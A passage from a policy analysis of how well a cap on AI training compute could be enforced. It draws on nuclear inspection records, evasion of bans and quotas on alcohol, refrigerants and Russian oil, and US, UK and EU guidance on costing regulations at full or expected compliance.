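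That figure is more likely to be too low than too high for AI. Most of the 23 states had little interest in a bomb, and several had American protection. By contrast, the states best able to break a compute cap already want the models it would forbid.

The Additional Protocol has a much better record. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment or separation plant while the protocol applied to it, and Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under the protocol. Tougher inspections may have deterred others. But signing is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can refuse, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. Evaluations are also slow. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force for undeclared material or activities.

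### How long programmes stay hidden

The median delay in the table of violations is five years. To turn the delays into a yearly chance of discovery, an analyst can divide the number of discoveries by the total number of years that the programmes spent hidden:

yearly discovery rate = discoveries ÷ total years hidden

The seven programmes stayed hidden for a total of 55.5 years, which gives a detection rate of about 13% a year. This assumes every programme was equally easy to find.

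The true discovery rate must be lower if any programmes remain undiscovered, because they add hidden years but no discoveries. Two such programmes, each hidden for 20 years, would lower it to about 7%. Recent programmes are especially likely to be missing, because if discovery often takes a decade, many that began after 2016 would still be secret.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if other countries know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. South Africa, which built its bombs before joining the NPT, announced in 1993 that it had dismantled a handful of them. The argument about prestige is much weaker for AI. A government could use a model for hacking or weapons research without revealing that it exists, so an analyst should allow for more undiscovered violations than in the nuclear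 record.

These rates suggest using the lower part of the 10% to 40% yearly range proposed earlier for a state hiding 10,000 H100-equivalents. If construction again takes a year, a yearly rate of 13% gives enforcers about a 14% chance of finding the site before it passes 10^25 FLOP, and a rate of 7% gives them about an 8% chance. Better satellites and open-source investigators might raise these chances, but four of the seven discoveries depended on events outside inspectors' control: a war, a defector, an attack or a ship that needed repairs.

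The nuclear record looks good mainly because bombs take so long to build. No non-nuclear-weapon state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT. Iraq's weapons programme was discovered only after ten years, which was soon enough because Iraq still hadn't built a bomb. A data centre that stayed hidden for that long could train dozens of forbidden models.

Most discoveries also started with someone outside the inspectorate. Baker concludes that the IAEA finds suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies and has no comparably thorough way to search for them itself. It then visits the site and produces findings that other governments are more likely to believe. A compute agency would probably need the same arrangement, which depends on rival governments sharing their intelligence.

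The US National Academies estimated the largest stockpile of nuclear material, or the largest programme to produce it, that might escape detection. For a compute cap, a similar estimate might be more useful than a single probability of detection. If at most 5,000 chips could stay hidden, governments could set the cap high enough that those chips would take several years to exceed it.

### Chips and fissile material

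Chips and fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) are both scarce and hard to make, and their makers tend to depend on foreign help. Governments helped other states build 70 of the 241 fissile material plants that Fuhrmann and Tkach list, and 27 of the 31 countries on the list received such help at least once. Buying from foreign suppliers can leave a trail of orders and payments, and the chip industry has even fewer suppliers at its most difficult steps.

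Chips have far more civilian use than nuclear enrichment and separation technology. At the peak in 1987, 22 countries were running 99 enrichment and separation plants, whereas the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. The IAEA treats one missing significant quantity of nuclear material as a possible anomaly that inspectors must resolve. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for. If the significant quantity for a 10^25 cap were 1,000 H100-equivalents, those chips would amount to roughly a thousand significant quantities before the cap began.

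It is also harder to tell forbidden use from permitted use. War on the Rocks places computing clusters between missile silos, which satellites can count, and fermenters, which might be making beer, vaccines or pathogens. The ambiguity of fermenters is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, as are disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. A cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips can serve customers, intelligence analysts and a forbidden training run. An inspector who examined the chips closely enough to tell these uses apart could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power.

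States have sometimes accepted similar intrusions. Baker points out that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Rapid improvement would make any fixed standard for chips outdated. The IAEA's 2001 glossary set a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, and the 2022 edition uses the same figure. But computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to Scher and Thiergart, so an evader can fit more computing power into a site too small for satellites to find. The compute needed for a given capability is also falling. A compute agency would therefore have to revise its significant quantity every year or so, and each revision would reopen the argument over how many sites to inspect.

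Physical traces help nuclear inspectors most after a site has closed. The uranium particles in Iran survived long enough for inspectors to collect them, but chips leave no residue. If an evader moved the servers out, inspectors would find an empty hall with unusually high electrical and cooling capacity.

Before that point, nuclear inspectors have less of an advantage than people often suppose. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) review methods that collect air and other samples across whole regions, but a centrifuge plant gives off very little. The Daily Beast's *Iran's Nuclear Black Box* quotes an unnamed retired US intelligence official who thought a secret enrichment plant would be easy to hide in a Tehran warehouse. A large data centre, by contrast, needs a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat.

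Weapons materials are also easier to remove than trained models. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, seal it and ship it out of the country, as governments did with Syria's declared chemicals. A trained model is a file that an evader can copy before inspectors arrive. Governments that discovered a weapons programme late could often still remove or limit what the violator had made, but with AI they may learn only that the model exists.

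Baker is cautiously optimistic that these problems are manageable if governments prepare. He would start with an incomplete inspection system that governments could strengthen quickly, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. But the NPT took effect in 1970, Iraq's programme came to light in 1991, and the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors the powers they needed, followed only in 1997. A government that expects dangerous models within a few years can't wait 27 years for a similar change.

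## Illegal supply under bans, quotas and price caps

Estimates of how often states break arms treaties are rough, because nobody knows how many secret programmes remain undiscovered. There is better evidence on rules for ordinary goods, because analysts can compare the illegal trade with the size of the market. The ratio of illegal to legal sales measures how much people evaded the rule, while the fall in total use from the baseline measures what the rule achieved. Critics of bans often cite the ratio as if it measured what the ban achieved.

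### Alcohol Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Bootleggers didn't report their sales, so economists have to infer consumption from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used statistics on crime, mental illness and deaths, including deaths from cirrhosis. They estimate that drinking fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years.

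By the late 1920s, nearly all the alcohol Americans drank was illegal, but they were still drinking about a third less than before Prohibition.

Cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests are imperfect proxies for drinking. Cirrhosis usually takes years to develop, so deaths in 1921 partly reflect drinking before the ban, and arrests depend on how strictly the police enforce the law. Other policies and events also reduced drinking around 1920. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills, 2004) uses state-level data to separate these influences and attributes a fall of only 10–20% in cirrhosis to constitutional Prohibition. The Cato Institute, which argues that Prohibition failed, cites an older estimate that alcohol purchases fell 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30. It also points out that consumption was lowest during the depression of 1921, so the ban probably didn't cause all of the early drop.

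Even a modest fall in drinking may have saved lives. A research column that Naked Capitalism republished as *Legalise It* attributes 4,493 extra infant deaths a year to the repeal of Prohibition. Infant mortality rose as much in counties that stayed dry as in neighbouring counties that allowed sales, which suggests that people crossed the border to drink. An analyst who only compared the dry counties with the wet ones would have concluded that repeal did no harm.

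### Smuggled refrigerants

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Rich countries had to stop most production by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Factories in developing countries could therefore legally make CFCs long after rich countries had banned them.

Many American drivers still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*, some repair shops bought the refrigerant illegally because they didn't want to pay the high legal price or replace old cooling systems. The Minnesota Daily reported that CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the US black market. At those prices, a smuggler who faced no penalty beyond losing the goods could lose about 85–90% of shipments and still break even. Officials estimated that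 smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds in a year, and authorities had confiscated 1.5 million pounds. Even if all the seizures had happened in that year, authorities would have caught only about 7%.

Taxes had created much of the price gap before the ban. The Roanoke Times reported in 1995 that a 30-pound cylinder cost $70 in Europe and $242 in the US. Duties and excise taxes of almost $6 a pound account for essentially the whole difference. Estimates of the amount smuggled were rough. According to the same article, US officials informally agreed on about 10,000 tons a year, while the campaign group Ozone Action used 22,000 in its calculations.

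*A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, published by an industry body, reports that the illegal trade may have reached 38,000 tons a year worldwide in the mid-1990s, equal to 20% of legal trade. The world had used roughly a million tons of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, so smuggling replaced only about 4% of the original market. As richer countries finished their phase-out, smuggling shifted to developing countries. By 2006, the UN Environment Programme estimated that smugglers were taking up to 14,000 tonnes a year there.

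The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London-based campaign group, thinks exemptions helped CFC smuggling grow. Producers could still make CFCs for essential uses and for developing countries' needs, and traders could import them for repackaging. Smugglers only had to label new CFCs as meant for a permitted purpose. A compute cap that exempted chips for inference would create a similar opportunity for mislabelling.

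### Secret production of CFC-11

After 2010, the Protocol allowed almost no CFC production anywhere. Two years later, atmospheric measurements began to show that somebody was making more.

CFC-11 is mainly used to blow insulating foam. It leaks slowly out of old foam, so its concentration in the air should have declined faster and faster once production stopped. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The gap in concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most emissions occur, and the southern hemisphere had widened by 50%. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. The team calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, although countries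 reported almost no production.

That estimate needed two corrections, one downward and one upward. Changes in atmospheric circulation could explain up to half of the apparent increase. Most of the gas probably went into foam and hasn't escaped yet, so production must have been larger than emissions. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) later put unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018.

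In 2019, Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern mainland China. Nobody had located the rest by 2021. The Chinese government inspected factories and announced tougher enforcement, but its inspectors found much less illegal production than atmospheric measurements implied. Emissions nonetheless fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the violations. The fall came too early for the pandemic to have caused it, and Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably responsible.

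Exposing the violation took more than five years, and stopping most of it took about one more. By then the foam contained an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will keep leaking. If the fall in emissions lasts, this will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) also concludes that the world seems to have avoided any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

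The apparent scale of illegal CFC-11 production depends heavily on what it is compared with. Legal production was close to zero, so almost all new CFC-11 was illegal. But emissions had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, and the increase from illegal production was about 4% of that peak.

A legal exemption in the Montreal Protocol may harm the ozone layer more than the cheating did. The Protocol never restricted the use of banned substances as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators expected only 0.5% to escape and production to decline. Instead, that use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the material escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a new estimate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

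### Quotas on HFCs

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The EU limits HFC sales with quotas, and in 2018 it cut the quota to 63% of the original level. EIA's *Criminal trade in climate-harming HFC refrigerants flourishes in EU* reports that imports into many member states still rose that year.

EIA compared customs records with the official register of quotas. It concluded that importers may have illegally sold HFCs with the warming effect of 16.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 16% of the quota. This method counts gas that importers declared to customs without the quota for it. It misses smuggled gas that was undeclared or declared as something else, and HFCs inside imported equipment.

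To see what the quota still achieved, let q be the quota as a share of the baseline and e the illegal trade as a share of the quota. Then:

share of the intended cut kept = 1 − e × q ÷ (1 − q)

With the quota (q) at 63% of the original level and illegal trade (e) at 16% of the quota, the EU achieved 73% of the cut it intended. If EIA's method missed half of the illegal trade, the EU achieved about 46%. Both figures assume that Europeans would have kept buying HFCs at the original level without the quota.

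Later estimates of the illegal trade are higher. Table.Media's *Illegal imports of climate gases remain high despite EU regulation* (2024) puts it at 20–30% of legal trade. The quota had fallen to 45% of its original level by then, so even at those rates the EU would have kept 75–84% of the larger cut, a higher share than when evasion was lower.

But EIA's *More Chilling Than Ever* finds that HFC imports, measured by their warming effect, had not declined since 2019, even though the quota fell by more than a quarter in 2021. Some imports are for re-export or exempt uses, so this doesn't prove that illegal sales filled the gap. Reported seizures fell, but EIA doesn't know why. It suggests that enforcement may have weakened or smugglers may have become more careful. Enforcers of a compute cap would have the same trouble interpreting a fall in chip seizures.

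### Sulphur dioxide from power stations

Nearly every company obeyed the American programme against acid rain. Congress created it in 1990, and it limited sulphur dioxide from the largest coal-burning power stations from 1995 and from most others from 2000. The government issued a fixed number of allowances, which companies could trade. At the end of each year, companies had to surrender one allowance for every ton they had emitted.

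Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and the owners reported the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If an instrument failed, the EPA filled the gap with a deliberately high figure, which gave owners good reason to keep it working. For each ton not covered by an allowance, a company owed $2,000, rising with inflation, and had to give up one allowance from the following year, and the EPA didn't have to prove harm or intent.

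In the 1990s an allowance usually cost between $100 and $200. At $150, a violator would save $150 a ton if it escaped punishment and lose about $2,150 if it didn't, so a 7% chance of punishment was enough to deter. When allowances briefly cost about $1,600 in 2005, the chance needed to deter rose to around 35%, but the monitors still made punishment much more likely than that. Compliance stayed close to 100%, and emissions from the power stations fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to below 9 million in 2007.

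The programme didn't cause all of that fall. Cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from the western US attractive even without a limit. In 1995 the covered plants emitted 39% less than their allowances permitted, which suggests that complying was easy at first. The monitors also depended on honest operators and an agency able to check them. China later installed similar instruments, but in the regions with the strictest limits, satellite data didn't confirm the falls in pollution that power stations reported.

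A compute agency could copy the EPA's treatment of missing data by assuming that a developer used any unexplained chip time for a forbidden run. Copying the allowances would be harder. A power station that needed to burn more coal could buy the right to do so, which left it little reason to cheat. Under a compute cap that bans every run above a certain size, a developer couldn't buy the right to a larger run.

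### The price cap on Russian oil

In December 2022, the G7 countries, the EU and Australia capped the price of Russian crude oil at $60 a barrel. They wanted Russia to earn less but keep exporting, so that world prices wouldn't jump. Their companies could ship or insure Russian oil only if the buyer paid no more than the cap.

Russia and its trading partners responded to the oil price cap by assembling a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with no Western owners or insurers. Analysts estimate the fleet's share of Russia's exports by matching ships' movements with ownership and insurance records. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that these tankers carried almost 90% of Russia's seaborne crude in June 2024. The cap binds Western companies, so a tanker that uses none of their services doesn't break it. Most of the shadow fleet's trade is therefore displacement, although the Kyiv School's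 figure is often quoted as the rate of evasion. Evasion would include a trader giving a Western insurer a false price, but nobody has a good estimate of how often that happens.

By mid-2025, Russian crude was selling below the $60 cap, and Western tankers again carried roughly half of Russia's seaborne oil. Compliance looked better because the cap no longer restricted much. The EU lowered its cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and $44.10 in February 2026, while the US kept its cap at $60. Governments also blacklisted individual ships, with nearly 600 on the EU's list by the end of 2025.

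The oil price cap's effect on Russian revenue is hard to isolate. Russia's budget income from oil and gas fell by about a quarter in 2025, and in January 2026 it was about half its level a year earlier. But world oil prices fell and the rouble strengthened over the same period. The US also imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies in October 2025, and the discount on Russian crude then widened to more than $20 a barrel.

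The discount is a better measure than total revenue because it removes changes in the world price. If Russia exports 3.5 million barrels a day by sea, a discount of $12 a barrel costs it about $15 billion a year. Part of that loss comes from the EU's own ban on Russian crude, which forced Russia to sell to more distant buyers. Russia also spent perhaps $10 billion on the fleet. Those costs count as a success for a policy meant to drain Russia's budget. Making evasion expensive would do much less for a compute cap if the evader could still afford to finish its model.

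### Where AI chips fit

Five features help explain why evasion differed so much between these cases. The last row applies if all the main chip-producing countries have joined a cap that also restricts hardware.

| Good | Producers | Measurement | Substitutes | Profit from evasion | Automatic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Anyone with a still | Only through proxies | Poor | High | None |
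| CFC-12 in the 1990s | Few factories, some still legal | Easy at the factory, hard at the border | Good for new equipment, costly for old | Resale at 6 to 10 times the foreign price | None |
| CFC-11 after 2012 | Unknown, probably small plants | Accurate worldwide, slow to locate a source | Available but dearer | Modest | None |
| HFCs in the EU | Few factories, mostly abroad | Customs records | Available for many uses | Large price gap | Loss of future quota, for registered importers |
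| Sulphur dioxide | A few thousand known boilers | Continuous | Cleaner coal, filters, bought allowances | Usually $100–200 a ton | $2,000 a ton plus an allowance |
| Russian oil | One state | Volumes easy, prices hard | Older tankers, non-Western insurance | The gap between the market price and the cap | None |
| AI chips under a shared cap | Very few factories | Easy at the factory, hard afterwards | Poor for frontier training | Possibly $270,000 a chip | None yet, but possible |

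**Producers.** Of the goods compared here, chips are the best suited to control through their producers. But the refrigerants show that having few producers is not enough if their output stays legal somewhere else, and export controls on chips have the same weakness. If every producing country joined a cap, the closest comparison would be CFC-11 after 2010, when violators had to make the gas themselves. They could do that in a small chemical plant, but advanced chips can't be made at that scale.

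**Measurement.** A factory can count finished chips as easily as barrels of refrigerant. Refrigerant emissions mix in the atmosphere, where the total can be measured even when nobody reports it, but inspectors have no comparable way to measure the total number of chips in use once they leave the factory. Without an independent total, a compute agency could believe that compliance was high for years after it had fallen.

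Demand for smuggled CFC-12 shrank as people scrapped their old cars, but demand for compute from developers who want frontier models would probably grow. These developers have only partial substitutes for a large training run, such as inference or distillation.

The $270,000 profit comes from the earlier example of a developer that could pay $300,000 for a $30,000 chip. The case is extreme, but a profit anywhere near that size would make chips more tempting to smuggle than any refrigerant.

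The EU's treatment of HFC importers shows the limits of automatic penalties. An importer that exceeds its quota loses twice the excess from its next quota, but this penalty doesn't affect a smuggler who never had one. Automatically cutting off a developer's chip supply would likewise not affect a developer that had no legal supply to lose.

Six cases can't show which feature matters most, particularly because the sulphur programme did well on almost every feature. The cases give some reason to expect high compliance from registered companies at monitored sites, and much less reason to expect it from anyone who already has unregistered chips.

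### Large evasion and failed rules

The compliance rate alone doesn't show whether a rule worked. Almost everybody who sold alcohol in the United States in 1928 was breaking the law, yet Americans drank less than before Prohibition. Western shippers found the price cap on Russian oil easiest to obey when it had the least effect, and the Montreal Protocol's exemption for raw materials allows damage without any violation.

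The latest outcome is also a poor way to judge a rule. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the hole grew to 10.5 million square miles, a year after one of the smallest since 1992. Weather caused most of the change. Scientists estimate that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still contained as much of the damaging chemicals as in 2000. If a powerful new model appeared while a compute cap was in force, the cap would likewise need to be judged against an estimate of what would have happened without it.

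In all these cases the harm, or in Russia's case the revenue, depends on the total amount. A single smuggled cylinder, for example, did little damage to the ozone layer. These cases are therefore a guide only to harms that add up across training runs.

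## Costing a cap at expected or full compliance

An analyst who has forecast how many developers will obey a compute cap must still decide whether to use that forecast when estimating the cap's costs and benefits. Full-compliance costing assumes that everyone bound by the rule obeys it. Expected-compliance costing uses the forecast level of compliance. Governments use both methods, and the same cap can show a large gain under one and a loss under the other.

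If every developer bound by a hypothetical cap complies, the cap prevents $100 billion of harm. It costs developers and their customers $60 billion in models they have to give up and costs the government $5 billion to enforce, so the net benefit is $35 billion. If the analyst instead expects 70% compliance, and harm adds up across training runs, the benefit falls to $70 billion and the compliance cost to $42 billion. Enforcement still costs $5 billion, so the net benefit is $23 billion.

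If one forbidden run is enough to cause the whole harm, the benefit falls much further. Suppose the cap binds five developers and each has an independent 70% chance of obeying. All five obey only 17% of the time, so the benefit drops to about 20. The developers that obey still give up models worth 42, and the net benefit is −27.

| Costing | Benefit | Compliance cost | Enforcement | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
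| Full compliance | 100 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| 70% compliance, harm adds up | 70 | 42 | 5 | 23 |
| 70% compliance, one run is enough | 20 | 42 | 5 | −27 |
| Mismatch: full benefit, 70% cost | 100 | 42 | 5 | 53 |
| Mismatch: 70% benefit, full cost | 70 | 60 | 5 | 5 |

Full compliance means only that the parties bound by the cap obey it. Suppose half of the benefit of 100 depends on Chinese developers stopping too, and American developers bear all the compliance costs of 65. A US-only cap then has a net benefit of −15 even if every American developer obeys. An analyst who reports 35 has assumed full participation, which is a much bigger assumption than full compliance.

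### What governments tell their analysts

A 1993 executive order requires US federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, explains how in Circular A-4, and some agencies add their own guidance. The order and guidance don't bind Congress or treaty negotiators, but they would apply to regulations that an agency wrote under a statute like the Sanders–Casar bill.

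The third edition of the EPA's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024) recommends that analysts normally include a full-compliance scenario and add scenarios with lower compliance where they have evidence for them. The EPA advises basing compliance rates on how well the same industry has complied with related rules or, if the industry has not been regulated before, on how well similar firms have complied with similar rules.

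The EPA assumed 75% compliance when it estimated both the costs and the benefits of a 2008 rule on lead paint in building renovation. It based that rate on the construction industry's record with health and safety rules. There is no comparable record for a compute cap. The construction industry also has many firms, so 75% can describe the share that comply. With only five frontier developers, 75% is a probability, and anywhere from none to all five could comply.

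The compliance section of OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) calls full compliance "often a reasonable default" when an agency has no evidence to the contrary or when compliance makes no difference to the result. If evidence suggests that some firms will disobey, the analysis should reflect it. An agency that still assumes full compliance should generally try to explain why it expects firms to obey and whether a different rule design would make them more likely to. Under this guidance, the default would be hard to defend for a compute cap, because a forbidden model might earn a developer billions and the penalties in present AI laws are far smaller.

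That version of the circular no longer appears to be in force. *Executive Order 14192* (Trump, 2025), signed on January 31, directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the September 2003 version. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation treats the Biden-era changes as rescinded. OMB's later guidance is also consistent with the older version. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) told agencies to discount future costs at 7% a year, one of the two standard rates in the 2003 circular, whereas the 2023 version used 2%.

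The 2003 text has no equivalent section on compliance, but both versions encourage agencies to consider how far firms comply with existing regulations when setting baselines (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). The 2003 text also treats inspections, reporting and penalties as alternatives that an agency should compare. An American agency can therefore still use expected compliance, but it no longer has the most detailed official advice on how to do so.

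The EPA's guidelines seem to have survived. They are still on the agency's website, and Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* uses them and the 2003 circular as the standard for criticising the agency's recent work.

British departments usually assume 100% compliance in their impact assessments unless they have evidence against it. The Treasury, in its appraisal manual the *Green Book*, also asks them to calculate "switching values", the points at which an uncertain assumption would change the decision. The European Commission measures the paperwork costs of EU laws with the Standard Cost Model, which counts what a normally efficient business would spend if it complied fully. The Commission doesn't use the model to forecast what a law will achieve. Its broader guidance lists monitoring, inspection and litigation separately as enforcement costs.

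Officials on both sides of the Atlantic therefore tend to start by assuming full compliance. The American guidance is the most explicit about when to depart from that assumption.

### The case for full compliance

A forecast of low compliance reduces a rule's expected total cost, but not the cost to a developer that obeys. If the cost of 60 falls equally on the five developers, each loses 12. At 70% compliance the expected total is 42, but a developer that obeys still loses 12, and perhaps more if its customers move to a rival that cheats. Legislators who saw only the lower total might underestimate how much they were asking of the industry.

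Assuming full compliance also makes options easier to compare. Suppose one team of analysts forecasts 50% compliance with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and another forecasts 90% compliance with a cap of 10^26. Their results may differ because of the caps or because one team trusts developers more. Assuming 100% compliance for both removes the second cause, but it also hides any real difference in how tempting the two caps are to break.

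Officials may have an incentive to forecast low compliance. Under the 2025 executive order, an agency must identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, and from fiscal year 2026 OMB limits the total cost of each agency's new rules. Clark confirms that agencies must still consider benefits in regulatory decisions, but the limit applies to costs. An agency close to its limit could cut the estimated cost of the example cap from 60 to 24 by forecasting 40% compliance. The order exempts national security rules, so a compute cap might escape the limit, but officials working under any budget for regulatory costs have the same incentive.

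Developers can influence compliance forecasts too. A company that opposes a cap could announce that it will train abroad or fight the law for years, which would lower expected compliance and therefore the cap's expected benefit. If analysts took every such threat at face value, companies could defeat a cap by threatening not to comply. Publishing an official forecast that 30% of developers will disobey might also encourage developers who would otherwise have complied to disobey, particularly if they think a rival is among the 30%.

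Expected-compliance costing also faces a moral objection, because it treats evaders' gains as a saving. When compliance falls from 100% to 70%, the cost of the cap falls by 18, which is the value that evaders and their customers get from forbidden models. Economists have argued for decades about whether to count offenders' gains. Becker counted them in his analysis of crime, and George Stigler objected in 1970 that society has no reason to value them. An analyst who agrees with Stigler would reduce the benefit to 70 but leave the cost at 60, for a net of 5.

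That total equals the one in one of the table's mismatched rows, but here it follows from a judgment about whose gains should count. Unless the analyst states that judgment, readers will reasonably take the figure for a mistake.

### The case for expected compliance

A cost-benefit analysis compares two forecasts, the baseline and what the EPA describes as the expected state of the world under the rule. An analyst who forecasts the baseline realistically but assumes full compliance with the rule credits it with benefits that nobody expects it to deliver. For example, on the earlier estimates, illegal trade meant that the EU's refrigerant quotas achieved only 46% to 73% of their intended cut in 2018, so an analysis that assumed full compliance would have overstated their effect by a third or more.

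Assuming full compliance gives particularly strange results for enforcement, because inspectors then achieve nothing and dismissing them all would raise the example cap's net benefit from 35 to 40. At expected compliance, the analyst has to estimate how much enforcement spending raises compliance. Raising compliance from 70% to 95% would add 15 to the cost. If the harm adds up across runs, it would also add 25 to the benefit, which would justify up to 10 in extra enforcement spending. If one run is enough to cause the harm, the benefit would rise from about 20 to nearly 80, which would justify up to about 45.

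OMB points out that analysts who assume full compliance with an existing rule will find no benefits in a new rule that exists only to improve compliance with it. The EPA gives the example of its ban on leaded petrol, which it introduced partly because drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars that required unleaded. An analyst who assumed that those drivers obeyed the earlier rule would have missed much of the reason for the ban.

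The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips raises this problem because it treats many of their rentals as having been restricted since 2023. If an analyst's baseline assumes full compliance with that reading, it leaves out those rentals, and the analyst will find almost no costs or benefits from the new rule. If the baseline is actual practice, the rule could remove up to nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. Only the second baseline would help in deciding whether the rule was worthwhile.

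An agency writing detailed rules for a cap would face a similar choice. Clark tells agencies that implement a new statute to compare their regulations mainly with the world before the statute. An agency that instead assumed developers were already obeying the new law would make its regulations appear to cost almost nothing.

Enforcers will probably also have to lower a compute cap as algorithms improve, and analysts may then count the same benefit twice. Suppose the original cap forbids 100 training runs and analysts, assuming full compliance, credit it with preventing all 100, but developers carry out 30 of them. A year later, enforcers lower the cap, which forbids another 50 runs. The new analysts include the 30 violations in their baseline, assume full compliance with the lower cap, and credit it with preventing 80 runs. Together, the two groups of analysts count 180 prevented runs, although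 only 150 were ever forbidden. If compliance stays at 70%, the actual number prevented is 105.

The EPA warns against comparing a baseline that reflects actual compliance with a policy that assumes full compliance. If the lower cap comes without measures to improve compliance, such as more inspectors or larger penalties, the analyst should assume that the existing rate of noncompliance continues.

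### Why multiplying by 70% is not enough

In the example, costs fell in proportion to compliance. In practice they often don't, because the firms that break a rule tend to be the ones for which obeying it is most expensive. OMB therefore recommends estimating the costs of compliant and non-compliant firms separately instead of scaling the total.

Suppose the cap binds ten developers. Seven would lose 3 each by obeying, and the other three would lose 13 each, for a total of 60. If those three all cheat, compliance is 70%, but the compliance cost is only 21, half the 42 you would get by taking 70% of the total. The result of the evaluation then depends on how much harm those three would do.

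| Share of the benefit that depends on the three evaders | Benefit achieved | Compliance cost | Enforcement | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 5 | 44 |
| 60% | 40 | 21 | 5 | 14 |
| 80% | 20 | 21 | 5 | −6 |

If the harm is spread evenly, the cap's net benefit is higher at 70% compliance than at 100%. Stopping the three evaders would cost 39 and prevent harm worth only 30, so exempting them would be better than making them comply. If the three account for 80% of the harm and still evade the cap, it costs more than the harm it prevents. The EPA says that selective noncompliance can change the sign of a rule's net benefit, and that noncompliance unrelated to cost is less likely to do so.

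The bottom row is closer to what one should expect from a compute cap. The developers with the largest runs and the most capable models would lose most by obeying, and their models are probably also the most dangerous. A small company that abandons a run just above the limit raises the compliance rate but prevents little harm.

Evasion adds costs that don't exist at full compliance. A developer that hides a facility may pay smugglers' markups, build separate power and cooling systems, and train more slowly. Society bears these costs whether or not inspectors find the site. If evaders in the original example spent 4 on concealment, the net benefit at 70% compliance would fall from 23 to 19. The analyst should also include what innocent developers spend on answering false alarms, unless the enforcement budget already covers it.

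Fines move money from the developer to the government without using it up, so OMB calls them transfers and lets analysts either leave out both sides or count both. Counting $2 billion in fines as a benefit of a cap, but not as a loss to developers, would make a poorly obeyed rule look profitable. Lawyers' time is a real cost, as is the lost use of any chips that the government seizes and leaves idle.

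Some developers will also do more than the rule requires. A company that can't predict the exact size of a run might stop 10% below the cap to be safe. The EPA lets analysts assume such over-compliance only in limited circumstances, and they must then count both its costs and its benefits. A margin this small probably matters little for a compute cap.

### Mixing full benefits with expected costs

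The false net of 53 comes from combining the benefit of 100 at full compliance with the cost of 42 at 70% compliance. It is higher than the true net at either level, which should make a reader suspicious. This error can arise without dishonesty if one team models the risk from frontier AI on the assumption that the cap holds, while another surveys developers about what they expect to spend or give up. If some developers plan to ignore the cap, their answers lower the cost estimate but don't change the benefit estimate.

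Opponents of a cap can make the opposite mistake. They might correctly say that a cap will leak and so prevent less harm, but still count the full cost of every run it forbids. In the example, that gives 5 instead of 23 if the harm adds up, and −45 instead of −27 if one run is enough. A developer that trains anyway still has its model, so the value of that model shouldn't be counted as a loss unless the analyst has adopted Stigler's view.

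The analyst should forecast compliance developer by developer, then use that forecast to estimate both the costs and the benefits of the cap. Partial compliance can reduce the two by different percentages. When one run is enough to cause the harm, 70% compliance leaves 70% of the costs but only about 20% of the benefit.

An analysis can also mismatch costs and benefits over time. Some developers might cancel large runs months before a cap takes effect, as soon as they expect it to pass. An analysis that counts the harm avoided in those months must also count the cancelled models as a cost. OMB asks agencies to attribute both the costs and the benefits of early compliance to the new rule, or to put both in the baseline. The EPA asks analysts who count an activity's benefits to include all of its costs, even when the benefits arrive years later.

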